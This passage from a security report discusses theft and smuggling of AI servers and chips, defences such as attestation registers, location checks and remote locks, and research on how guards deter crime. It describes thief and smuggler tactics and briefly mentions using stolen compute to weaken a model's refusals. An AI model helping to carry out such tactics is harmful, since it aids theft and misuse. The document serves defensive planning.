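The best-documented case involving Nvidia hardware included no known violence. On 29 August 2026, a truck with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets, reportedly worth $11.4 million, in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. It made several stops lasting hours, and investigators lost track of it in San Bernardino County. The buyers noticed in early September that the load was late, but the police did not receive a report until 13 September. No arrests had been made as of 9 November, according to RedState's *$11.4 Million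 in Nvidia Hardware Is Missing* (2026). KTVU's *$11.4M Oakland-based Nvidia shipment stolen en route to Texas* describes the shipment as Nvidia's own, but the police have not named the owner or the kind of hardware.

Some of the larger reported theft figures are doubtful. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* relays an industry estimate that more than $150 million in AI equipment was stolen in 2026, along with a claim that single thefts above $30 million now happen every week. At that rate, losses would reach $150 million in five weeks and $390 million in a thirteen-week quarter, which is more than CargoNet recorded for all cargo in the second quarter. Carrier Atlas' *$111M Semiconductor Heist Used Escort Cutoff, Fake Reroutes* describes a single theft of $111 million, but it relies on one bank executive and gives no place, date or owner.

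The reports also seldom mention stolen AI chips. The equipment NBC listed includes servers, cables, memory, drives and routers, but not GPUs. In April 2026 thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules on their way from Mississippi to Texas. Police have recovered switches, cooling equipment and copper wire. Losing such parts can delay a new data centre, but thieves can't run a model on them. A missing server, however, may well contain AI chips, even if the police report doesn't mention them.

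### Who buys the stolen hardware

Stolen goods normally sell at a steep discount, but restricted AI servers are an exception because American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying them openly. Nvidia's DGX B300 server costs roughly $550,000 in the United States and sells for more than $1.1 million in China, so a thief who smuggles one into China can earn more than a legitimate dealer would in the United States.

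Investigators told NBC that thieves often have overseas buyers before they steal anything, and American officials suspect there are buyers in countries under export controls, including China. Scott Cornell of TAPA Americas, an association of companies that protect cargo, estimates that six or seven in ten stolen shipments of all kinds end up abroad. Location signals from stolen components also suggest that they go overseas, but nobody has publicly established where any of the stolen data centre loads went. Verified Carrier, which vets truckers, has seen suspicious activity in India, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Colombia and Moldova connected with the thefts, but these could be where the fraudsters work rather than where the buyers are.

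The price gap suggests that most stolen AI servers go to businesses that can't buy them legally. A terrorist or hobbyist group in a country without export restrictions has little reason to pay double, especially when it could rent chips by the hour. It might still pay extra to a seller who asks no questions. The gangs have no evident interest in running models themselves and care little who the customer is.

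### What a stolen load could run

The $13 million load bound for Georgia would contain 23 DGX B300 servers if they were valued at the American price. Each server has eight chips, for a total of 184 chips. The estimate would be higher if the load consisted of complete racks, which hold 72 chips and cost about $3 million each.

| Value stolen | As eight-chip servers | As 72-chip racks |
|---|---|---|
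| $11.4 million (the Oakland load) | 20 servers, 160 chips | 3 racks, 216 chips |
| $13 million (the Georgia load) | 23 servers, 184 chips | 4 racks, 288 chips |
| $150 million (estimate for 2026) | 272 servers, 2,176 chips | 50 racks, 3,600 chips |

These numbers are based on the assumption that thieves took only top-end AI servers, which is certainly wrong for the yearly total and may be wrong for the Georgia load. IBTimes UK reported that the Georgia load weighed hundreds of pounds, but an eight-chip server weighs more than 220 pounds, so 23 of them would weigh more than 5,000 pounds. Either the reported weight is imprecise, or the trailer held something lighter and more valuable by weight, such as memory.

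Press reports can also be misleading about price. Olaf Groth, a business professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that a chip costing about $550,000 in the United States sells for $1 million or more abroad. Those prices are for a whole server, so anyone who treats them as chip prices will underestimate the number of chips in a load by a factor of eight.

Even one or two of these servers could run a large stolen model. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, or about 2.3 terabytes per server, so a 2-terabyte model just fits on one server and runs comfortably on two. Twenty-three servers could run 11 copies at once. A version with 4 bits per weight takes up 500 gigabytes and leaves most of a server free. A small workshop could supply the roughly 14 kilowatts that each server draws, about as much as a dozen American homes. A 72-chip rack is much harder to use because it needs liquid cooling and nearly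 ten times the power.

The same thieves could not steal enough chips to train a frontier model. RAND estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took thousands of GPU-years. If that means 5,000 years on the chips of the time, and each new chip does the work of about seven old ones, 184 new chips would need nearly four years to repeat that training. Developers now use tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model. At the server price above, 20,000 chips cost about $1.4 billion and would fill more than 100 loads like the one bound for Georgia. Even if every gang pooled what it stole, the full $150 million estimate would cover only about a tenth of those chips.

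A stolen load could, however, do the smaller amount of training needed to weaken a model's refusals. Chip theft therefore matters for misuse mainly when the thief, or the thief's customer, also has a capable model. For this kind of misuse, losing one server is nearly as serious as losing a truckload. Splitting a valuable shipment between four trucks limits the owner's loss from any one theft, but does little to stop a group that needs only one of the five or six servers on each truck.

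### Checking the driver and following the truck

Thieves used deception in 92 per cent of thefts of high-value technology, according to an estimate in Land Line. A gang may trick a freight broker into giving up a password, read the shipping schedule, and then book a load while posing as a real trucking company. It can also hire an honest driver under false pretences, a scheme called double brokering. The driver has convincing papers and delivers the load where the thieves asked. Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft* describes drivers who leave the loading dock unaware that they are part of a crime.

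The FBI advised shippers in April 2026 to confirm every pickup through a second channel before releasing the load, and to photograph the driver, licence, truck and number plates. The second channel should be a phone number the shipper already had, since a thief who controls a carrier's email can put any number in a message. Any change of destination on the road should be confirmed the same way. At the loading dock, staff should compare the driver and truck with what the carrier said it would send. A mismatch, such as a food company's truck arriving for six pallets of Nvidia hardware, may be innocent, but staff should phone to check.

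These checks establish whether the carrier is real, but they don't help if the thief works for it. Heavy Duty Trucking quotes a warning that a carrier with perfect credentials can unknowingly employ a planted driver. AI-generated identity documents make it easier to plant one. A carrier number that was recently sold also passes a check of the company's history. Shippers could refuse to give valuable loads to any carrier that changed owners in the past year, though this would exclude some honest firms.

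Once the truck has left, the owner faces the same problem as a data centre with distant guards. The 280 miles between Reno and the place where police found the empty trailer take about five hours at 55 miles per hour. An owner who learns of a theft when the delivery is a day late has no responders to send and doesn't know where the truck is. The alarm has to come from the truck, within minutes of an unplanned stop, a wrong turn or a lost signal.

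Thieves can jam a tracker, fake its position or throw it out of the window, and a complicit driver controls any tracking app on their own phone. It's safer to hide a second tracker among the pallets and raise an alarm when the two trackers' signals don't match. Hidden trackers sometimes work. Kundu reports in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* that investigators near Chicago found a trailer of stolen copper wire in June 2026 because its embedded tracker was still transmitting, although the thieves had changed the plates. The yard's owner then pointed them to a second trailer with $1 million of data centre equipment.

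Overhaul recommends treating the loss of an escort as a warning of theft and agreeing on a procedure beforehand. A sensible procedure would have the escort call the police at once, even if the collision looks like an accident. Telling the driver to stop somewhere safe also helps, provided the driver is honest.

Verisk found that loads worth several million dollars routinely travel as ordinary freight with no special security, although spending an extra $10,000 on protection would add less than 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $13 million load. Shippers can at least avoid attracting attention by leaving branding off trailers. In September 2026 thieves took two trailers containing about 40,000 pounds of sand from a warehouse in Fremont, California. One of the trailers had Nvidia branding.

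### Smuggling through front companies

A smuggler usually pays for the chips and lies about who will use them. Nobody reports a loss, because the shipment is paid for, arrives on time and has papers that look complete. Checks on drivers would not catch this, because the false information is in the sales records.

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. A Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said members of the network bought chips through intermediaries who claimed the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at a warehouse then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", before export.

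In March 2026 the department charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They allegedly set up dummy servers to satisfy inspectors while the real ones were elsewhere, and used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them. These are allegations, but inspectors should assume that other smugglers have thought of the same methods.

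Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in Operation Gatekeeper. Police have recovered less from freight thefts. The main recoveries they announced in May and June 2026 total about $7.5 million, including goods unrelated to AI, compared with the estimated $150 million in AI equipment stolen during the year. The difference may be partly because smugglers need companies, bank transfers and customs forms, which leave investigators much more of a trail than a truck thief with a false licence does.

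Non-state actors, like governments, can use front companies. Someone buying for a terrorist group could register a small business and order a server through it, and the sale would look much like any other. Distributors that check only large orders would miss it.

### Registers and physical counts

A register of serial numbers makes it harder to sell stolen chips openly. After two pallets of Nvidia graphics cards disappeared from São Paulo's Guarulhos airport, one of the cards appeared on a Brazilian marketplace in photographs that showed its serial number. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* reports that the serial number linked the card to the theft but did not reveal where the rest had gone. An online listing also led deputies in Texas to $700,000 of stolen Dell servers, according to a local news report that erek reposted in *Fort Bend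 County Deputies Seize $700K in Stolen Dell Servers*.

Both sellers were careless. A buyer who ordered the goods before the theft doesn't need a public listing and won't check a register. A register therefore works best if the companies a server still depends on after a theft use it too. Nvidia and the server makers could check serial numbers before they repair a machine or supply an update, and brokers could check before they buy. Owners would have to report thefts within hours, but many prefer to keep quiet to protect their reputation or avoid higher insurance premiums.

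The register should also identify each chip by something harder to transfer than a sticker. Recent AI chips can sign a message with a secret key built into the hardware, the same attestation that confidential computing relies on. A dummy server carrying a real server's label would fail a check that requires it to sign a fresh, random message, because it has no such key.

Inspectors can detect large diversions by checking a small sample of servers. If 100 of a site's 10,000 servers are missing and an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of discovering at least one is missing is about 95 per cent. If only one server is missing, the chance is 3 per cent. Governments worried about large-scale smuggling can rely on samples, but a small group needs only one server, so defence against non-state actors requires a complete count.

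The operator's computers can account for every running server by requesting a signed reply from it each day, so people need to count only what is switched off, meaning new deliveries, spares and retired machines. They have to open the boxes to do this. Someone from outside the storeroom should also take part, because otherwise an employee who stole a spare might be the one confirming that it's still there.

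### Location checks and remote disabling

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a way of verifying the location of export-controlled chips, and would oblige exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with.

One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Slow equipment can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Using several computers in different places can narrow the area.

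Estimating a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal is precise enough to show that a chip sold to a customer in Texas isn't in Shanghai. It is much less useful against a thief who stays in the country. Even an answer within 1 millisecond only narrows the location to a radius of 100 kilometres, which leaves many places to hide a chip. A thief can also keep the chip offline and still run a model whose weights are stored on a local server. If the chip stopped answering, the owner would know that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

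In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that customers can install to monitor their chips. Reuters reported that it could estimate which country a chip was in from communication delays. The software could help an honest customer notice missing machines or prove that none had left the country. Because it is optional, it provides little security against smugglers or thieves, who wouldn't install it.

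Remote disabling could keep thieves from using the chips they steal. A chip could require a signed permit from its maker or owner, valid for perhaps 30 days, and stop working unless the permit was renewed. Nobody would need to find a stolen chip or send it a command. Manufacturers could also ship chips locked and let the registered customer unlock them at the rack. A hijacked load would then be worth little more than its memory and metal, provided that thieves couldn't defeat the lock.

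Nvidia publicly opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Anyone who stole the signing key could unlock stolen chips, and anyone who blocked permit renewals could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI developers. A longer-lasting permit gives the operator more time to recover from such an attack, but it also lets a thief use stolen chips for longer. Locking chips only until delivery avoids most of this problem. After activation the chip would never need permission again, so an attack on the manufacturer would delay new installations without stopping existing ones. But the lock would not protect activated chips against theft from the data centre, which would rely on its walls and guards.

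A lock that stops stolen chips from working has to be part of the hardware, because a thief could remove a software lock by installing different software. Most chips already in use have no such lock, and replacing them would take years. A company that trains frontier models will want the newest chips anyway, but a group that only wants to run a stolen model could do so with a few old servers.

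## What guards and patrols deter

Guards can stop people who have started to break in (denial) and persuade others not to try (deterrence). The interruption calculation covers only denial, which a manager can measure in part by timing a guard's run to the vault. Deterrence is much harder to measure because the manager can't count the people who considered breaking in and decided against it. A year without a break-in may mean that the guards deterred everyone who considered it, or that nobody was interested.

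Deterrence and denial also overlap, because the people who are deterred are probably the least capable, whom the guards would have caught anyway. Suppose 100 people consider breaking into a site, and the guards would catch 90 of them. If the sight of the guards deters 75 people regardless of skill, two or three of the other 25 get in, instead of ten. In the worst case, all 75 come from the 90 who would have been caught, so the guards face fewer attempts but ten people still get in and the weights are no safer.

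A developer therefore needs to know which attackers guards deter, as well as how many. Nobody appears to have published a trial of guards at an AI data centre. The best evidence comes from ordinary crime in city streets and railway stations, so it applies to some attackers much better than others.

### The chance of arrest and the length of the sentence

In the simplest theory of deterrence, people weigh what they might gain from a crime against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A 10 per cent chance of five years in prison and a 5 per cent chance of ten years both come to an average of six months. If people thought this way, doubling sentences would deter them as much as doubling arrests.

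In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, Nagin finds good evidence that a higher chance of arrest prevents crime, but little evidence that longer sentences do. In Florida, for example, punishments become much harsher at 18, when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts, yet two economists found almost no sudden drop in offending at that age. In a national survey, young men who had reached the age at which their state treats offenders as adults thought they were more likely to be jailed for stealing a car, by about 5 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

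Very long prison sentences deter some crime. Californians with two serious convictions, who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, had about 20 per cent fewer arrests than similar offenders with only one. Nagin thinks the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit, and he concludes that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence.

He also narrows the traditional rule that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment, because nearly all the evidence for it concerns the chance of arrest and hardly any concerns what happens in court afterwards. One explanation is that arrest itself harms people, who can lose their job and the respect of their family whatever the judge decides. Some unpleasant consequence is still necessary. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a strong incentive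 to pay.

NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment. It draws on an earlier essay by Nagin, so it isn't independent support. NSI (2024), an American research company, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, which few researchers have measured. Its effect is also unclear in theory, since some people would rather get a prison sentence over with.

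Only the risk that people perceive can deter them. A hidden sensor raises the actual chance of detection and gives guards more time, but it doesn't deter an intruder who doesn't know about it. A broken camera may still deter a passer-by. A uniformed guard can raise both the perceived and the actual risk, provided that the guard can act against an intruder who isn't deterred.

Police work has a similar division. Nagin describes officers as "apprehension agents" when they catch offenders after a crime and as "sentinels" when their presence prevents one, and he thinks most deterrence comes from the second role. Faster responses to emergency calls have not led to more arrests, probably because most people call long after the offender has left. Guards at a data centre with working alarms, however, can learn of an intrusion while the intruder is still there.

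### Police posts in Buenos Aires

Cities usually send more police to places with more crime, so a simple comparison can make it look as if police cause crime. Researchers therefore look for cases in which police moved for some other reason, and terrorist attacks have provided several.

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government put a round-the-clock police guard on every Jewish and Muslim institution in the country. The officers were there to prevent another bombing, but their presence could also deter car theft. *Do Police Reduce Crime* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) uses records of 794 car thefts from April to December in three neighbourhoods with 876 blocks, 37 of which contained a guarded institution. It compares how thefts changed on guarded blocks and on blocks further away.

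Guarded blocks averaged 0.081 fewer thefts a month than they would have if thefts there had changed as they did on other blocks. The average on blocks more than two blocks from a guarded institution was 0.108, so the guards appeared to prevent about 75 per cent of thefts. Arrests can't easily explain the difference, because jailing a thief would reduce thefts on guarded and unguarded blocks alike.

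Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that thefts did not fall one or two blocks from the officers' posts, except in August, the first full month, when they also fell one block away. They suggest that thieves needed time to realise that the officers had to stay at their posts. This is a warning for any site with fixed guards, because people who watch it for a few weeks learn how little of it each guard covers.

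Private security firms in the richest districts of Buenos Aires put their guard booths about 100 metres apart, or about one per block. At that spacing, a square data centre campus with 500-metre sides would need 20 posts along its 2-kilometre fence. Covering each post day and night takes five people, so the fence alone would take 100 guards. Most sites will put a few guards at gates and important doors, and use cameras, sensors and patrols for the rest.

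Whether a post is worth its cost depends heavily on what it protects. In Buenos Aires, a police post cost about $3,428 a month and prevented about $680 worth of car theft, although it may have prevented other crimes. A data centre post costing $300,000 a year would pay for itself by preventing the theft of one $550,000 server every 22 months. A post is likely to add less at a site that already has good security. In Buenos Aires, additional police reduced thefts less on blocks with a bank, public building or petrol station, which already had guards, lights or people around.

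Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the data in a paper also called *Do Police Reduce Crime*, and they doubt that the officers deterred anyone. Their main objection is that thieves may have left the guarded blocks and stolen cars nearby, which would raise thefts on the comparison blocks and make the guarded ones look safer by comparison. The new posts may also have taken police from other streets, and a parking ban outside the institutions left fewer cars to steal.

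They therefore separated blocks within three blocks of an institution from those further away, and compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with identical theft records before the bombing. This left 307 blocks, 21 of them guarded. Thefts changed no differently on guarded blocks than on distant ones, while nearby blocks had about 0.06 more thefts each per month. Most of the original effect had come from one neighbourhood, Belgrano.

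The reanalysis is also limited, because 15 of its 21 guarded blocks had recorded no thefts in the months before the bombing, which left the police very little crime to deter. Donohue and colleagues themselves say the data don't support firm conclusions. The 75 per cent figure is best treated as the optimistic end of a wide range.

### London, Washington and three tests of patrols

After suicide bombers attacked London's transport system on 7 July 2005, police greatly increased their presence in the centre of the city for six weeks. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008) uses records of the hours officers worked in each borough, which the Buenos Aires researchers lacked. Police hours per resident rose by 34.6 per cent in five central boroughs compared with the rest of London, and crime fell by 11.1 per cent. Most of the extra hours were overtime, so the outer boroughs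 kept their normal level of policing.

In a survey, about 70 per cent of inner London residents had noticed more police. Combined theft, robbery and violence fell, but burglary and criminal damage didn't. Draca and colleagues had expected this difference because burglars and vandals often work at night or in residential streets, while the extra officers stood in stations and busy public places. The effect also ended when the officers left. A developer that adds guards for a month after a threat should expect the deterrence to last about a month.

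The bombs could also have reduced crime by keeping tourists and commuters out of London, leaving fewer people to rob. But Draca and colleagues note that crime was significantly lower in the six consecutive weeks when the extra police were on duty, with no similar run at any other time that year. In the published version of the paper, Draca, Machin and Witt (2011) estimate that 10 per cent more police activity reduces crime by 3 to 4 per cent.

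The study of Washington has the advantage that police presence rose and fell several times. Klick and Tabarrok (2005), in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, examined 506 days, during which the national terror alert rose to "high" four times, for a total of 65 days. On high-alert days the city had about seven fewer crimes per day, or 6.6 per cent. The district around the National Mall, where the White House and Congress are, had about 15 per cent fewer. Midday underground ridership was almost as high as usual, so a shortage of tourists to rob doesn't explain the fall.

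It is harder to tell how many extra police caused the effect. Someone told Klick and Tabarrok unofficially that officers moved from three 8-hour shifts to two 12-hour shifts, which would put 50 per cent more of them on duty, but the police would neither confirm nor deny it. The police also turned on a network of cameras during alerts, so the cameras may have caused some of the effect.

A randomised trial removes many of these doubts because researchers choose at random which places get more guards. Nagin describes one in Minneapolis, where 3 per cent of addresses and street corners had produced half of all calls to the police. Researchers roughly doubled patrols at a randomly chosen set of these hot spots, and calls about crime there fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

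The trial most similar to guarding a data centre took place at railway stations in south-west England. Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017), in *Lowering the Threshold of Effective Deterrence*, randomly assigned stations to receive extra patrols by unarmed private security agents, who carried trackers. Over six months, those stations got 41 per cent more visits and 29 per cent more minutes of patrol than the others, and victims reported 16 per cent fewer crimes. The agents had far less power than police officers, so uniformed guards can evidently change people's behaviour without the threat of a gun or a night in custody.

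| Place | Extra presence | Change in crime | Fall for each 10% of extra presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, guarded blocks | About 220% | 75% fewer car thefts | 3.3% |
| London, five central boroughs | 35% | 11% less crime | 3.2% |
| Washington, National Mall district | 50%, unconfirmed | 15% less crime | 3% |
| Minneapolis hot spots | About 100% | 6–13% fewer calls about crime | 0.6–1.3% |
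| Railway stations in England | 29% more patrol minutes | 16% fewer crimes reported by victims | 5.5% |

The agreement between the first three rows is weaker evidence than it looks. The Buenos Aires figure relies on a rough guess at how many officers were on the street before the bombing, and falls by half under another reasonable guess. The Washington figure depends on the rumour about shifts. Only the London study had good records of both police and crime.

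A study published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, found that crime didn't fall when police increased patrols in selected areas for seven days at a time. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect even half as large as those in Buenos Aires and London. Perhaps few people noticed a week of extra patrols, whereas everyone in London knew why there were police at the station. In that case, a developer can't assume that additional guard hours deter anyone unless outsiders can see them.

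These percentages also describe places with hundreds or thousands of crimes. If a data centre attracts one serious attempt every ten years, a 15 per cent reduction means one about every twelve years. No developer could detect that change in its own records. The studies give good reason to think that visible guards deter some people, but a developer can't use them to work out how much of its protection it can safely leave to deterrence.

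### How long a patrol should stay

Koper's *Just Enough Police Presence* (1995) used observations from the Minneapolis trial to estimate how long officers should stay at a hot spot. He measured the time between their departure and the next crime or disorderly act. Stops of at least ten minutes kept a place quiet for longer than driving through did. The benefit was greatest at about 14 or 15 minutes, after which longer stays added less and less.

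A guard who spends 12 minutes at each stop and 3 minutes walking to the next can cover eight places every two hours. A guard in a car could pass them much more often, but the people Koper studied took more notice of someone who got out and stayed. But he studied street corners, where people may leave when an officer stays and return later. Someone who has planned a break-in for weeks can wait 12 minutes for a guard to move on. At a data centre, a longer stop is probably more useful for inspection than for deterrence, because it gives the guard time to try the doors and look for cut wire or unfamiliar equipment.

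### Unpredictable patrols

If guards keep to a timetable, anyone who watches them can learn when to break in. Suppose a site has one guard team and two doors. A break-in does 3 units of damage at the first door and 1 at the second, but none if the guards are there. The attacker can find out how the guards divide their time and picks the door where a break-in would do the most damage on average.

| Guard plan | Expected loss at the first door | Expected loss at the second door | Loss the attacker can cause |
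|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first door | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always at the second door | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Half the time at each, at random | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Three-quarters of the time at the first, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three-quarters at the first, on a known timetable | 3 while the guards are away | 1 while the guards are away | 3 |

If the guards spend a share *p* of their time at the first door, the expected loss is 3(1 − *p*) from an attack there and *p* from an attack at the second. These are equal when *p* is three-quarters. With any other share, the attacker can cause a larger expected loss by choosing the door where it is higher. The best plan is therefore for the guards to spend three-quarters of their time at the first door and the rest at the second, at randomly chosen times. This limits the expected loss to 0.75 without adding guards.

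The last two rows have the same ratio, but in the last row the guards leave the first door at six every evening, so an attacker can be certain of causing a loss of 3. Guards who vary their own rounds easily fall into habits, so a computer should randomize the schedule.

Los Angeles International Airport began randomizing its police checkpoints and dog patrols in 2007 with a program called ARMOR. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes how the airport police used it to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport and send dog teams through the terminals. The police entered how much they would lose from an attack on each target and how much various attackers would gain. ARMOR was designed for attackers who could learn from observation how often each place had police, but not where the police would be on a particular day. It calculated the best probabilities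 for covering each place and used them to draw each schedule at random.

The attackers' aims matter because they may not want what the owner most fears losing. If a thief in the two-door example values both doors equally, the thief goes to the less guarded one. The owner can then have the guards spend slightly more than half their time at the first door, which sends the thief to the second and reduces the expected loss to about 0.5. But if the attacker wants to do maximum damage, the expected loss under the same plan is about 1.5. An owner who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect does better with the 3 to 1 plan.

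Nobody can show that ARMOR's randomized patrols deterred a terrorist, because attacks on any one airport are too rare to measure an effect. Randomizing patrols still makes sense at a site with more doors than guards. But anyone who sees the schedule in advance can plan around it, so guards should be told of each stop only shortly beforehand. A team patrolling the far fence may also take too long to reach an alarm at the vault, so a separate response team should stay near the weights.

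### Which attackers guards put off

Opportunist thieves who want copper cable, laptops or spare drives most resemble the criminals in these studies. They can steal from many other places, so a few visible guards, good lighting and regular patrols probably persuade many of them to leave. That protects the developer's property, but hardly any of these thieves could have obtained the weights.

Organised gangs also want to avoid prison, but they can plan around guards. They can watch the site, count the guards, buy information from an employee and bring enough people to overpower a lone guard. If the reports of rammed escort vehicles are right, even off-duty police officers didn't deter the cargo thieves. If a gang's leaders hire others to go in, the people who see the guards don't decide whether to go ahead.

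Guards mostly delay gangs, which have to spend more time preparing and recruit more people, any of whom might talk to the police. A gang is more likely to give up if it expects to fail, so a developer should let outsiders see that a second team would respond and that the doors would hold until it arrived. A single guard in a glass booth deters less, because a gang can see how many people it has to overcome.

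The risk of arrest is least likely to deter ideologues who are willing to go to prison. The Y-12 activists, who waited beside the uranium building until a guard appeared, had plainly accepted that risk. A protester may even want a public trial.

Someone willing to be punished may still be deterred by the prospect of failure. An activist who wants to publish a model's weights gains nothing from being arrested at the outer door. If guards deter this person at all, it is because they might arrive before the copying finishes. The developer can create that effect by improving its ability to stop a theft and letting people know. But it shouldn't rely on the effect, because committed people can misjudge their chances.

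Guards are supposed to let insiders in, so adding more at the entrance hardly changes an insider's risk of being caught. Misusing a valid login is more like fraud than robbery, and Nagin reports that robbery depends much more on visible policing. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected.

Insiders may nevertheless be among the easiest attackers to deter by other means, since most have a lot to lose, but only if they believe that someone would notice. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for almost a year without anyone stopping him, and the threat of a long prison sentence is unlikely to worry an employee who expects to go unnoticed too. Besides telling staff about its monitoring, a developer can raise the risk of being caught by searching people at random as they leave. If guards search one departure in ten, someone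 carrying out a drive has a 10 per cent chance of being searched on a single trip and a 41 per cent chance of being searched at least once in five trips.

A remote intruder who uses stolen passwords or software flaws never meets a guard, and may live in another country and not know which building holds the weights. Doubling the patrols would not change the intruder's chance of success or risk of arrest. Guards affect such an attack only if the network can't be entered from outside, so that someone has to visit the site or persuade an employee to help. The intruder then has to consider the same risks as a gang or an insider.

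### Whether visible guards advertise something valuable

Visible guards also show people that there is something worth guarding. A thief who sees three armed officers around an unmarked trailer learns more about its contents than from a logo. Visible protection could in principle attract skilled thieves while deterring unskilled ones, which would leave a developer worse off.

How much guards reveal about a site depends on what outsiders already know. A large data centre has its own power lines, rows of cooling equipment and, usually, public planning documents, so guards at the gate reveal almost nothing new. But if only one of six similar buildings has a second fence and its own patrol, outsiders could infer that it holds the weights. The developer can avoid this by giving all six the same outer guards and putting the additional protection for the weights indoors, where only people with access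 see it.

Trucks and small offices are better candidates for secrecy, because nothing about them attracts attention unless they have visible guards. If one truck in 20 carries AI servers and only that truck has an escort, thieves know which one to rob. Escorting one ordinary truck as well reduces their chance of choosing correctly to a half, at twice the cost. This won't fool thieves who have paid the driver or read the shipping schedule. Against them, the owner is better off with an escort that stays out of sight and can call the police quickly.

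## Whether guarded attackers move elsewhere

An attacker deterred by a data centre's guards may give up, or may switch to breaking into another site, bribing an employee or taking over a customer's account. Criminologists call such a switch displacement. If every attacker switched and did just as much damage another way, guards would protect the building without making the weights or the public any safer.

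### Kinds of displacement

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five forms of displacement: offenders may change the place, time, target, method or type of crime. Guerette calls it replacement, not displacement, when new offenders take over from those who stopped or went to prison. The table includes replacement because the victim may not notice the difference.

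| What changes | On the street | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar tries the next street | A gang breaks into another site that holds the same weights |
| Time | A dealer works later at night | An intruder waits for a public holiday |
| Target | A thief steals from shops instead of homes | A thief goes after a smaller company's model |
| Method | A dealer takes orders by phone | A gang bribes a technician instead of cutting a fence |
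| Type of crime | A robber turns to fraud | A gang gives up on weights and steals chips |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over the corner | Another gang takes up the same buyer's offer |

Displacement can still leave society better off. If a project prevents 100 crimes in one area and causes 50 more next door, it has prevented 50 overall. Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, and malign when they do more. It would be benign if a thief settled for a weaker model that anyone can download, and malign if a gang stopped attacking the building and threatened an engineer's children instead.

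Protection can also spread to nearby places that nobody guarded, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders often don't know which areas the extra police cover or how long they will stay, so they avoid more places than they need to.

### What evaluations of crime prevention found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which people commit it. Many of the evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement, making 572 checks in all. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 per cent of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent.

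| What might have changed | Number of checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

These are percentages of checks, so they don't mean that a quarter of the crimes moved. Guerette and Bowers could weigh a project's benefits against any crime that moved nearby in only 13 of the studies, where the displacement was smaller than the gain on average. Two later reviews had similar results. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found diffusion of benefits more likely than displacement, and *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, found that displacement was uncommon.

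Nearly half of the checks in the 2009 review were for crime moving to another place, and fewer than a tenth were for offenders changing method. A developer needs more checks on method than on place, because an attacker who wants its weights is more likely to change method than to go elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, an online chapter of Guerette's guide, also warns that some displacement is undetectable, because offenders may move to another police force's area or turn to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

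### Jersey City

Most researchers have looked for displacement only after finding that a project worked. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) made it the main question. The researchers chose two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one known for street prostitution and the other for drugs and violence. They marked out an inner and an outer zone around each area, where police were told not to do anything extra. The drug area, which previously had two officers, got a nine-officer task force, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. Trained observers watched single blocks for 20 minutes at a time, more than 6,000 times.

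Prostitution on the targeted streets fell by almost 70 per cent in the first month. It also fell in the surrounding zones, by 38 to 64 per cent after the researchers adjusted for citywide trends. Drug activity in the other target area fell by 55 per cent in the first month. It fell by 33 to 80 per cent in the zones around that area, but there was so little to begin with that chance could explain the declines.

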